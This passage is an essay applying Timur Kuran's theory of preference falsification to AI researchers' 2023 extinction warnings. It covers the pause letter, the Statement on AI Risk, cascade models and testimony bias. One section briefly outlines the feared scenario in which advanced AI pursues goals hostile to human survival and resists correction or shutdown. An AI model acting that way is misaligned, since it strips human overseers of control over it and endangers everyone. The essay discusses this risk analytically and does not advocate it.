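# Preference falsification and AI researchers' private concern about extinction risk before 2023

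## The 2023 warnings and the question they raised

In the spring of 2023, hundreds of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers publicly endorsed warnings that AI could cause human extinction, a worry that few of them had voiced before. They may have held the worry privately and concealed it. This would be an example of what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, which is misrepresenting what one wants or thinks because of perceived social pressure. They may instead have picked up the worry from one another, or formed it after seeing the AI systems that companies released that winter and spring.

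### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

The sequence began on 30 November 2022, when the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary conversation. It was free to use while the company gathered feedback (OpenAI, 2022). For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after the launch. Media attention rose tenfold after the launch, and journalists increasingly linked AI with danger and quoted experts on it. These figures describe what journalists wrote, so they cannot show what researchers thought. With so many more articles, more researchers' worries would probably have reached print even if no researcher had changed their mind, which complicates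 any count of expressed concern.

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. The company announced that the model had earned top-level scores on standardized tests, including the bar exam (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, is dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Much of this "pause letter" concerned propaganda, lost jobs and the need for regulators, but it also included the question, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

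The institute had approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures before publication. The signatories included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. Counts of the signatures differ. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 on 29 March. On 31 March, Reuters reported more than 1,800 in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, while Akhil (2023) claimed over 30,000 in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*. The lower figures may cover only names the institute had checked. None of the totals reveals much about AI researchers in particular, since the institute invited the public to sign.

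On 1 May, the *New York Times* published an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and had worked at Google since 2013. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reported that he had left the company to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had not signed the pause letter. He also told an interviewer that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would surpass human intelligence, according to Fortune's report of 4 May 2023. His case shows how hard the question is to answer, because he gave reasons both for having held back and for having only just become alarmed.

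The most direct warning followed on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which this account calls the extinction statement. The signatories endorsed a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement when it was released. Hinton and Bengio headed the list. Below them were Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of three leading AI companies. Loosley (2023) posted a copy of the list's opening to a mailing list the next day, in *Hundreds sign statement "AI is a doomsday extinction-level risk"*. That copy also includes Ilya Sutskever,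 OpenAI's chief scientist, and three scientists at Chinese institutions. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety noted that signatories included people who had written standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, and said it had verified signatories by email or personal contact. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, had not signed, and neither had Meta's other leaders.

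This group differed from the one behind the pause letter, though the two overlapped. Few people at the leading labs had signed the March letter. Fortune reported on 30 May 2023 that Altman had complained it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The new statement was a single sentence with no policy demand, which made it easier for a company executive to sign.

Many signatories of the statement were not AI researchers. The Center for AI Safety sorts them all into "AI scientists" and "other notable figures", and the second category includes philosophers, climate scientists, politicians and, in a later, longer version of the list, the musician Grimes. The organizers first showed the statement to a few eminent experts, including Hinton. It then circulated at several of the major labs, where employees added their names, and some of those employees may have known who had signed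 before them.

Some AI researchers had publicly raised concerns about advanced AI before 2023. According to Akhil, more than 5,000 scientists had signed the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines stating that advanced AI could bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth". In 2019, Russell published a book on the problem of controlling AI. The puzzle is therefore about the researchers who had not spoken, and about warnings of extinction specifically, which are much stronger than warnings of profound change.

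### What the signatories endorsed

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that AI will lead to the death of every human being. In the scenario that AI safety researchers discuss most, developers build systems that surpass people at most tasks, including planning, without knowing how to give those systems exactly the goals they intend. The systems then pursue goals that conflict with human survival, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) quotes the Future of Life Institute's view that the danger comes "not from AI's potential malevolence or consciousness" but from its competence. Other scenarios begin with people who use AI to do something catastrophic, such as designing a pathogen. A researcher can worry a great deal about other harms from AI, such as biased decisions, misinformation and unemployment, and still think extinction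 is far-fetched.

The extinction statement contains no scenario, date or probability. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the organizers wanted a short text to unite experts who might disagree about specific risks and remedies. As a result, a signature is weak evidence of how worried the signatory was, because someone could sign in good conscience whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or 50 percent.

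At least one signatory did not believe in the risk. Two days after the release, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had read the sentence he signed as comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which he thought worth taking seriously without panic, and had paid too little attention to the word "extinction".

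Signatories of the pause letter agreed with it even more loosely. Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 of its early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. A large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter. Most wanted to slow the field down or to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. These responses are reason enough to distinguish signing a statement from believing it. But the sample is small, self-selected and limited to the pause letter, so it is not a basis for estimating how many people signed the extinction statement in Schneier's spirit.

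### Private beliefs and beliefs about others

A person's *private belief* is what they think and would say if they trusted that they were anonymous. Their *public belief* is what they say or sign under their own name. The two can differ, since a worried researcher may keep quiet and an unworried one may sign a warning.

For this reason, a sudden rise in expressed concern is ambiguous. Imagine a field of 1,000 researchers in which 50 people warn of extinction one year and 400 do so the next. All 400 may have been worried from the start, with only 50 willing to say so at first, or only 50 may have been worried at first and another 350 became worried later. The public record would be the same in both cases, so only evidence about private beliefs before the rise can distinguish them.

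Four more concepts describe how people's beliefs depend on one another, and an example of ten researchers at lunch can illustrate them all. Suppose seven of the ten privately worry about extinction, and each of the seven guesses that hardly anyone else does.

- A *second-order belief* is a belief about what other people believe, such as each researcher's guess about the other nine.
- *Pluralistic ignorance* is a state in which many members of a group wrongly think their own view is rare in it, as the seven worried researchers do.
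- *Common knowledge* exists when everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. If someone ran a secret ballot and whispered the result to each researcher separately, all ten would know that seven were worried, but none could be sure that the others had heard. Reading the result aloud at the table would make it common knowledge.
- *Social proof* is treating the fact that others hold a view as a reason to hold it. One of the three unworried researchers might hear the result and start to worry because seven respected colleagues do.

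The same announcement can therefore both free the seven to say what they already think and change what the other three think. An open letter with famous names at the top is one such announcement, and the Center for AI Safety wrote that it meant the extinction statement to create "common knowledge" of experts' concern.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that many researchers were already worried, kept quiet because they expected to be penalized for speaking, and spoke once that risk fell. Hendrycks took roughly this view when he told Roose that many people in the field had voiced such concerns only in private. Another is that the concern spread from person to person, as researchers who had not been worried saw Hinton, Bengio or their own colleagues give warnings and took this as a reason to join in. A third possibility is that researchers separately changed their minds about what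 was coming after trying ChatGPT or GPT-4 and noticing how much it could do.

Timing alone cannot show which of the three processes was at work. The extinction statement came exactly six months after ChatGPT's launch and only eleven weeks after GPT-4's. The processes can also occur together, both across the field and within a single person. GPT-4 might have alarmed a few prominent scientists, whose warnings might have made it safer for quietly worried colleagues to speak. The growing number of people speaking might then have convinced others who had thought little about the risk. The realistic question is therefore how much each process contributed, and the answer may differ between groups such as senior professors and young employees of AI companies.

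Some critics suspected a further motive. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, accused "AI bros" of raising the alarm to distract the public from present harms such as data theft and the spread of bias (Goudarzi 2023). Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that industry leaders were proposing regulation that would further cement their own power. If some executives signed for such reasons without believing the warning, they too were falsifying their beliefs, but by feigning concern rather than hiding it, as a worried researcher who stays silent does. The suspicion is much more plausible for people who run AI companies than for university scientists with no company to protect.

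### Why the answer matters

Politicians and scholars have treated the signatures as evidence about the risk itself. Within days of the release, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*. That September the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, repeated the statement's wording before the United Nations General Assembly, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of states' legal duty to regulate AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes halting the race toward AI far beyond human ability, cites the "hundreds of luminaries" who signed in 2023 as evidence of a broad consensus in the field.

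The weight an outsider should give such a consensus depends on how many people reached it independently. If researchers had been hiding their concern, many of those who signed had made up their minds earlier, before there was a crowd to follow. If the concern spread by copying, several hundred signatories were repeating the judgements of a few people.

A standard formula from statistics shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that *n* people each estimate a risk, that their estimates are equally reliable, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The average of all the estimates is then only as reliable as the average of this many fully independent ones:

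*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With 350 people and no correlation, the result is 350. A correlation of 0.01 reduces it to about 78, a correlation of 0.1 to about 10, and a correlation of 0.5 to 2. The signatories gave no numerical estimates, and these correlations are only illustrations. But in their case too, even modest copying removes most of the extra weight that a long list of names seems to carry.

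Researchers' views can be correlated even when they don't copy one another. Those who separately changed their minds because of GPT-4 were all reacting to the same system, and if its fluency misled one of them about how close machines were to human intelligence, it could have misled the rest. Researchers who had worried in silence for years may have read the same few books. Hidden concern is better evidence than copied concern only to the extent that people reached it independently. A claim that spreads by copying may still be true, since the few people everyone copies may have excellent reasons for it.

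Before 2023, an outsider could reasonably have assumed that most AI researchers were quiet about extinction because they saw little danger of it. If many were hiding their concern, that assumption was wrong, and a lack of public alarm among experts is less reassuring than it appears.

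## Kuran's theory of preference falsification

Kuran developed his theory to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the people who lead them. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) draws its evidence from France, Russia and Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, the CIA concluded in a study that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from abroad, declared in public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive. In early 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland, where he was in exile, that his generation would die before the revolution came.

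In Kuran's explanation, people who come to dislike their government hide it as long as the opposition looks weak, which keeps it looking weak. A minor event can then lead a few people to speak out, which makes speaking out safer for others, and a government that seemed unshakeable can lose its support in days.

The paper appeared in April 1989. By the end of that year, communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe. Kuran (1991) used the same theory in *Now Out of Never* to explain why hardly anyone had expected their fall. His 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, extended the theory from revolutions to India's caste system and US racial policy.

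### What a speaker weighs

In Kuran's full theory, a person deciding what to say in public weighs three kinds of benefit, or "utility". *Intrinsic utility* comes from the outcome of the debate, such as living under a better government. *Reputational utility* comes from how other people treat someone who holds the stated view, and it can be negative. *Expressive utility* comes from saying what one really thinks. People who pretend to hold another view lose this last benefit, and many also feel resentment or humiliation.

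Kuran leaves intrinsic utility out of the 1989 model because one person's statement has almost no effect on the outcome. A researcher who wants strict AI regulation gains almost no intrinsic utility from being the 351st name on a list. This assumption is reasonable for most researchers but poor for Hinton or Bengio, whose words could influence a government. Without intrinsic utility, the model has a trade-off between reputation and honesty, which Kuran calls "integrity" in 1989.

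The trade-off can be written down. Let *x* be a person's private position, from 0 (entirely with the established view) to 1 (entirely with the opposition). Let *S* be the share of people they expect to back the opposition in public. Their two payoffs are:

backing the established view: *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

backing the opposition: *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*)

Here *f* and *F* are the reputational rewards from each camp. Each reward grows with the size of its camp, because members give one another company, support and a sense of importance. *N* is the reward for honesty, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. As *S* rises, the payoff from backing the opposition rises and the payoff from backing the established view falls. The person switches at some value of *S*, called their *threshold*, which is the share of others who must already publicly back the opposition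 before that person will.

Suppose, for illustration, that each reward is worth ten points multiplied by the quantity in its brackets. A person then speaks for the opposition when 10*S* + 10*x* is at least 10(1 − *S*) + 10(1 − *x*), which simplifies to *S* ≥ 1 − *x*. Someone with a private position of 0.8 waits until 20 percent are speaking for it, and someone at 0.3 waits until 70 percent are.

If the reputational rewards double and the reward for honesty stays the same, even a person at 1, who agrees completely with the opposition, waits until 25 percent are speaking. If everyone in the group were at 1, nobody would go first, and an outsider would see unanimous support for a view that no one held.

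A threshold therefore depends on both what a person believes and how much social pressure they face. A worried researcher with an insecure job and an unworried one with tenure could have the same threshold, so when someone spoke does not show how worried they had been.

### The ten-person example

*Now Out of Never* illustrates the theory with a society of ten people whose thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks out regardless of what the others do, so public opposition stands at 10 percent. It stays there because the next two people need 20 percent and the rest need more.

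Then a small event, perhaps a bad encounter with an official, lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10. The other nine thresholds stay the same.

| Person | Threshold | Share already speaking | What the person does | Share speaking now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | speaks | 10% |
| 2 | 10% (was 20%) | 10% | speaks | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | speaks | 30% |
| 4 | 30% | 30% | speaks | 40% |
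| 5 | 40% | 40% | speaks | 50% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | speaks | 60% |
| 7 | 60% | 60% | speaks | 70% |
| 8 | 70% | 70% | speaks | 80% |
| 9 | 80% | 80% | speaks | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 90% | holds out | 90% |

The arithmetic works only if people count those already speaking and leave themselves out. If they counted themselves, the second person would have reached 20 percent by joining, and the original group would not have been stable.

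This chain is a *reputational cascade*, in which each person who speaks reduces the social penalty for the next person to speak. Private beliefs need not change, whereas in an informational cascade people treat what others say as evidence and give less weight to their own information.

The invented payoffs from earlier show how far public and private opinion can diverge. Under them, a person's threshold is 1 − *x*, so the ten people's private positions can be worked out from the table. Before the change, five people lean toward the opposition, one is undecided and four lean against it. The change moves the second person from 0.8 to 0.9, which raises the group's average private position from 0.53 to 0.54, but public opposition rises from 10 percent to 90 percent. Public opinion understated support for the opposition before the cascade, when four people who favored it were hiding their view,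 and overstates it afterwards, when three people who lean toward the old view are hiding theirs.

The result is also sensitive to small changes in people's thresholds. If the third person's threshold were 30 instead of 20, the same change in the second person would raise opposition only to 20 percent. Kuran built on threshold models from sociology, and Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, had already concluded that it is risky to infer individuals' preferences from a group's behavior. Inferring researchers' private beliefs from the length of the 2023 lists would carry the same risk.

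A cascade can also begin without any change in private opinion or in penalties. If the original ten came to believe, wrongly, that two of them were speaking, both people with thresholds of 20 would join in. That would raise the actual share speaking to 30 percent, and others would follow until it reached 90 percent. Kuran proposed measuring this kind of instability on a scale from 0 to 1, as the size of the possible jump minus the push in expectations needed to start it. For the original ten it is 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7, even though the group looks calm.

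In the main examples of Kuran's 1989 paper, nobody is willing to speak out alone, so a change in private opinion can set up a cascade but cannot start one. The penalties for speaking out or people's guesses about one another must also change. Kuran notes that the governments of Louis XVI and the Shah had both eased repression before they fell.

In Kuran's theory, leaders can convince people that hidden discontent is widespread, win over those who are not yet discontented, and make joining the opposition more rewarding. A famous scientist who warns of extinction may do all three in one interview. So even if Hinton's warnings did set off a cascade, that would not show that the people who joined in had already agreed with him.

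### Pretending and keeping quiet

Preference falsification means pretending to hold a view other than one's own. A researcher who privately worries about extinction but tells a reporter that the idea is science fiction is falsifying their preferences. Changing the subject instead would be *self-censorship*, which means keeping quiet about a view without pretending to hold another.

Kuran's 1989 model assumes that everyone publicly backs one side or the other, so nobody in it can stay silent. This assumption suits a dictatorship. When the Shah founded a new party four years before the revolution, most politically significant Iranians rushed to join it, and staying out would have been conspicuous. Nobody demanded anything comparable of AI researchers, and someone who worked on machine translation could spend a whole career without stating a view on extinction.

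This changes the theory's predictions. People who merely keep quiet have not lied, so they feel less strain and gain less relief by speaking. In the formula, their extra reward for honesty is smaller, so their threshold is higher. A field full of self-censoring people could stay silent for a long time even under mild pressure.

People who misstate their preferences usually have to misstate what they believe as well, because they need reasons for the preference they claim to have. Kuran calls this *knowledge falsification*. A worried researcher who wanted to seem unworried might say that human-level AI was centuries away, or that engineers could always switch a dangerous system off. Colleagues and students would take this as an expert's judgement and might adjust their own views.

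In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran argues that preference falsification does lasting damage. Nobody can think through every question alone, so people draw much of what they believe from public discussion. When no one dares to make certain arguments in public, a younger generation grows up without hearing them and comes to sincerely support the established view that others had only pretended to support.

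Concealing a belief can therefore cause it to die out. If senior researchers had hidden their concern in the 2000s, their students might have heard few arguments for it and felt no concern by 2020. An anonymous survey that found little worry among those students would be accurate, but it would not show that their teachers' silence had contributed. This possibility is hard to check, but it means that low private concern at one date does not rule out preference falsification earlier.

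### Hindsight and testimony

Before a cascade, each person knows only their own preferences and perhaps those of a few friends. They could poll everyone else, but a poll takes time and money, and most of the benefit would go to others. Governments that conduct polls may keep the results secret. *Now Out of Never* cites the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion. Each issue carried a reminder to researchers that it was not meant for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances". Because preference falsification misleads the discontented too, even revolutionaries fail to see a revolution coming.

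Afterwards the same event looks inevitable, because the cascade brings grievances into the open and historians who search the earlier record for them will find plenty. Kuran gives the example of Marxist historians who treat the strikes in the decade before 1917 as a sign of the approaching revolution but overlook that strikes had been far more common in the decade before that. He also cites experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in which people who had learned an outcome overestimated how much they and others had known beforehand. Training reduced this error but did not eliminate it.

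It is easy to make the same mistake about the history of AI by collecting early warnings after May 2023, such as Russell's 2019 book and the Asilomar principles, and concluding that concern had been building for years. To show that, one would also have to count the researchers who considered the question in those years and were not worried, and they left far less evidence of their views.

Testimony given after a cascade has further problems, because people gain by saying they had agreed all along. Kuran argues that after a revolution, many people find it prudent to claim they lost faith in the old order earlier than they did. Former officials have a strong incentive to say they served only out of fear. Even after ordinary elections, more people claim to have voted for the winner than actually did.

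The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a mild American case, in which several people told him they had never liked diversity programs but "couldn't say so until now". Some of them were probably telling the truth, but anyone who had changed their mind that month, or who was now hiding support for the programs, could have said the same thing.

Interviews could overstate how many signatories had hidden their concern. If 30 of 100 signatories had worried for years, and 20 of the other 70 now say they had too, an interviewer would report that half had been hiding their concern. Those 20 need not be lying, because people's memories of what they used to believe shift toward what they believe now.

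Researchers who still think extinction is far-fetched may become less willing to say so once the most admired people in the field have said the opposite. Interviews conducted afterwards would then exaggerate both how worried researchers are and how long they have been worried.

However, AI researchers have conflicting incentives when they describe their past views. A person who claims long-standing concern looks farsighted, but also invites questions about why they kept quiet or kept building the systems. Testimony against the speaker's interest deserves more weight than other testimony. Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views, admitting a late change of mind that someone trying to look farsighted would have no reason to invent.

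Kuran's preferred remedy is to use documents written before the change. He praises the historian Alexis de Tocqueville, who based his account of the French Revolution almost entirely on records from before 1789, such as minutes of assemblies, voters' instructions to their deputies and confidential government files. Tocqueville found that French people of all backgrounds had tried to conceal what they used to think.

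Kuran could not always meet this standard himself. His evidence that many Iranians resented having to join the Shah's party comes from accounts written after the revolution, and he warns in a note that such people had reason to say they had resented it. The Iranian case therefore supports his theory less strongly than it first appears to.

### How well the theory fits AI researchers

Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. Concern about extinction combines a belief about how probable extinction is with a preference about what governments and companies should do. A researcher might put the chance at 5 percent but oppose any pause in AI development because they expect AI to cure diseases, while a colleague might put the chance at 1 percent and want a pause. Either could hide their probability estimate, their policy view or both. "Knowledge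 falsification" is the more exact term for hiding the estimate.

The difference matters because private positions stay fixed during a cascade in the 1989 model. That is a fair simplification for preferences, since learning that my neighbor hates the Shah tells me little about whether I do. It works less well for probabilities, because an expert's estimate gives other people a reason to revise theirs. A reputational cascade among AI researchers would probably change some private beliefs as it spread, and those changes would be hard to distinguish from a greater willingness to state existing beliefs.

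Kuran does not think that falsification requires a repressive state, and no state punished researchers for worrying about AI. In Yascha Mounk's interview *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, he said that an intellectual may hide a view for fear of ostracism, criticism or ridicule, and that academics who are stigmatized can lose friends as well as standing. In one respect, peer pressure fits his model better than state repression does, because the people who impose the penalties are the same people who may change sides. The pressure weakens as they switch, whereas a secret police force can keep making arrests while opinion turns against it.

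Mounk drew a comparison with journalism, where leading American publications dismissed the idea during the pandemic that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory. Then *New York* magazine ran a long article that took the idea seriously, several others did the same, and within weeks it had become respectable. No government had enforced the taboo or lifted it. But as Mounk says, evidence for a leak had also been accumulating, so the journalists may have been responding to evidence as well as to one another. The case shows that a taboo among professionals can vanish quickly, but it is ambiguous in the same way as the AI warnings.

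Penalties from peers are usually mild, which limits how much the theory can explain. A researcher might expect disapproval, a lost collaborator or a rejected grant application. That could easily silence somebody who is slightly worried and unsure, but it is much less likely to silence somebody who thinks that everyone they love may be killed. On Kuran's account, people with the strongest convictions find pretence hardest to bear and should speak first. So it is more plausible that many researchers hid a moderate concern than that many hid a severe one.

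Kuran assumes for simplicity that everyone faces the same rewards and has the same expectations about others. But AI researchers had different audiences, because a researcher's reputation depends mostly on their own laboratory, subfield and funders. Researchers could therefore have been falsifying their preferences in opposite directions at the same time. Some in university computer vision groups might have hidden their concern about extinction to avoid embarrassment, while some at nonprofits founded to prevent extinction might have hidden their doubts about the risk.

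Silence is the weakest evidence of preference falsification. A researcher who said nothing about extinction before 2023 may have been hiding a worry, but may also have considered the idea and rejected it, never thought about it, or felt that it lay outside their competence. Kuran's theory applies only to the first case, which an outside observer can't distinguish from the others.

Speaking out doesn't reliably show what a person privately thinks either. In *Private and Public Preferences*, Kuran (1990) points out that a person who joins a riot against the government shows only that they would rather riot than not, and may not want a different government. Similarly, Schneier signed the extinction statement without believing in the risk.

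### Whether the theory can be wrong

Critics can object that hidden preferences can explain any outcome after the fact, because nobody can see the thresholds and one can always choose a set that fits. A proponent can attribute a sudden shift in public opinion to concealed views, and the lack of a shift to thresholds that were in the wrong order.

The range of uses gives this objection some force. Macy and Evtushenko, who study threshold models, list many applications of these and related models, including the Iranian revolution, the Soviet collapse, audience booing, crime sprees, school shootings, failed stock market launches and what they call the autism epidemic. A theory that can be applied this widely needs independent evidence in each case.

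*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) turns Kuran's theory into a computer simulation in which many individuals react to one another. The researchers found the original theory incompletely specified and had to add detail before the simulation would run. The refined version produced rare but sweeping cascades, as Kuran had described. This shows that his assumptions can generate such cascades, but not that any real event came about in this way.

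Kuran has two replies to the objection. One is that his theory makes a risky prediction, that revolutions will continue to surprise people. In a 1995 article he wrote that anyone could refute this with a theory that accurately forecasts revolutions, including their timing. The reply is sound but of little use here, because many processes are hard to forecast. If GPT-4 had suddenly changed the minds of hundreds of researchers who had hidden nothing, that would also have been a surprise.

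Kuran gives a more helpful reply in *Sparks and prairie fires*, where he accepts that data on hidden preferences are scarce and argues that nobody collects such data until a theory gives them a reason to. He points to the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organization, which was developing ways to detect shifts in private opinion and measure the gap between private and public opinion. He hoped that researchers would soon be able to track how close a society was to revolution, although he saw that publishing the result might set off the revolution or prompt the government to prevent it.

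That hope has not been fulfilled. Thirty years later, Kuran and Romero (2019), in *The Logic of Revolutions*, still describe key influences on a person's decision to protest as unobservable. But forecasting a cascade is much harder than finding out whether people are hiding their views. A forecast requires the order and value of nearly everyone's threshold, and the ten-person example shows that one wrong figure can ruin it. Detecting concealment only requires comparing what people say under their own names with what they say when they trust that they are anonymous, or in a list experiment, a survey method that keeps individual answers secret.

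This makes the theory testable in the case of AI researchers. If many of them were hiding their concern, they should have expressed clearly more of it in anonymous answers before 2023 than in public, and their private concern should have risen much less than their public concern when the warnings came. If private concern was low and rose along with the signatures, concealment in the years just before 2023 explains little of the surge.

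## The case that researchers had been hiding their concern

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told Roose that the extinction statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had expressed concern only in private. He said it was a common misconception, "even in the AI community", that there were only a handful of "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. He was describing both self-censorship and pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge how many others privately share a view.

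The Center for AI Safety gave a similar reason for publishing the statement. It wrote in a preamble that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that it hoped to overcome this obstacle. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, told *Wired* that he hoped people would be able to discuss the threat without fear of mockery.

Hendrycks was well placed to hear researchers' private worries, but he couldn't easily tell from those conversations how common the worries were. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 researchers are worried, and that 60 percent of them talk to him about extinction at some point, while only 2 percent of the others do. He would hear from 30 worried researchers and 19 unworried ones. He could then honestly report that many people in the field share his concern, even though only 5 percent do.

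LeCun made the opposite claim in a Facebook post, writing of a "heretofore silent majority of AI scientists and engineers" who don't believe in extinction scenarios or who think people can make powerful AI safe. Both men were sure the silent researchers agreed with them. The center's preamble was worded more cautiously than Hendrycks's claim. It referred to a "growing number" of concerned experts, a number that can grow only if some people change their minds or enter the field.

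### Krueger's account of raising the subject

The AI researcher David Krueger has described what it was like to talk about extinction in those years. In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, then a leading center for deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. He was already worried, but he kept a low profile at first because he didn't know how people would react. He remembers the topic first coming up over drinks, when a labmate asked what would happen once AI became superhuman. Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth". Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy, and he doubts that his attempt to explain helped.

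In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that AI could become far more intelligent than people and would then probably wipe them out. Krueger recalls that the book's wide coverage annoyed virtually all AI researchers, who saw it as ignorant speculation. Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, thought people had read too much science fiction. He went on Radio Canada to play down the danger, then sent the interview to the research group's mailing list with an article criticizing an open letter from the Future of Life Institute.

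Krueger replied to the whole list that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely. The thread had 66 replies, including 21 from him and 11 from Bengio. Krueger says this put him "out of the closet", the same metaphor Hendrycks later used. At first, almost everyone he talked to about the risk mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering.

By 2016 the reactions had softened. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had set out practical research questions, and a top machine learning conference had held its first workshop on the subject. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and tell him about their own specialty. He felt they were politely changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs, as if he were in a cult. Bengio had also moved from dismissing the concern to thinking that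 a few people should probably work on it while everyone else dealt with more pressing problems.

Krueger wrote this account about a decade later. He also says that he initiated the extinction statement, so he has a stake in a story about early warnings that proved right. The email thread is firmer evidence than his memories of conversations, because it was written at the time and sent to many people. It shows that a student who raised this worry could expect a long argument with an eminent supervisor in front of his colleagues. But Bengio was willing to have that argument, and Krueger went on to do a PhD in the field.

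In *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 article for *New Scientist*, Krueger wrote that the main reasons more experts weren't speaking up were "cultural and historical", an explanation that doesn't rely on concealment. After several cycles of hype and disappointment, he argued, most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had turned to narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. They dismissed outsiders who raised the alarm as ignorant, although in his experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves.

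Krueger published the article before the extinction statement, so he could not have tailored it to fit the statement's list of signatories. By his account, most of his colleagues had never considered the danger, so they had no concern about it to hide.

### What a worried researcher stood to lose

Some of the ridicule came from the most respected people in the field. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. TIME's *Yann LeCun* quotes LeCun calling existential fears about AI "preposterous" and likening them to an "apocalyptic cult". That profile dates from the boom in generative AI, so it shows that ridicule continued after the first warnings, but not how common it had been before them. Krueger's article opens with an example from outside the field, a White House press secretary who couldn't suppress her laughter when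 a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone.

Ridicule doesn't silence everybody. For decades, other scientists mocked LeCun's idea that artificial neural networks could imitate the brain, and he kept working on it. Someone with his temperament would have a low threshold for speaking out in Kuran's model. The theory that researchers hid their concern is about people who minded mockery more or were less sure of their view.

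Even without ridicule, the association with science fiction could hurt a researcher. AI had been through "winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed after the field promised too much. A researcher who warned that AI might overpower humanity had to assume that someone would build AI that powerful, and colleagues who remembered the winters could hear this as the same overpromising. Senior researchers were only partly protected. According to Krueger, deep learning researchers dismissed Stuart Russell's warnings because they associated him with an older approach to AI.

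The evidence that researchers feared for their funding and jobs is much weaker. Krueger describes mockery, but not a lost grant or a rejected job application. LeCun has suggested that money favored the worried side. According to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, he said that a small number of radicals had the backing of "wealthy-yet-terrified donors" and major influence on policymakers.

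LeCun was attacking these people, so he had a reason to exaggerate their power. Still, a researcher who wanted to work on AI safety could find money for it by the mid-2010s, when Elon Musk gave about $10 million for a research program run by the Future of Life Institute. That money would have done little for someone who wanted to stay in computer vision and depended on a sceptical department head for promotion. But because it was available, a general fear of losing funding can't explain silence across the whole field.

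Employees of AI companies had another reason to be careful, since their warnings would reflect on their employer's products. Hinton's reason for leaving Google fits this. This pressure may have outlasted the stigma. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the departing researcher Jacob Coxon as saying that senior people still soften their words for the press and express fear in private.

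### Waiting for permission to worry

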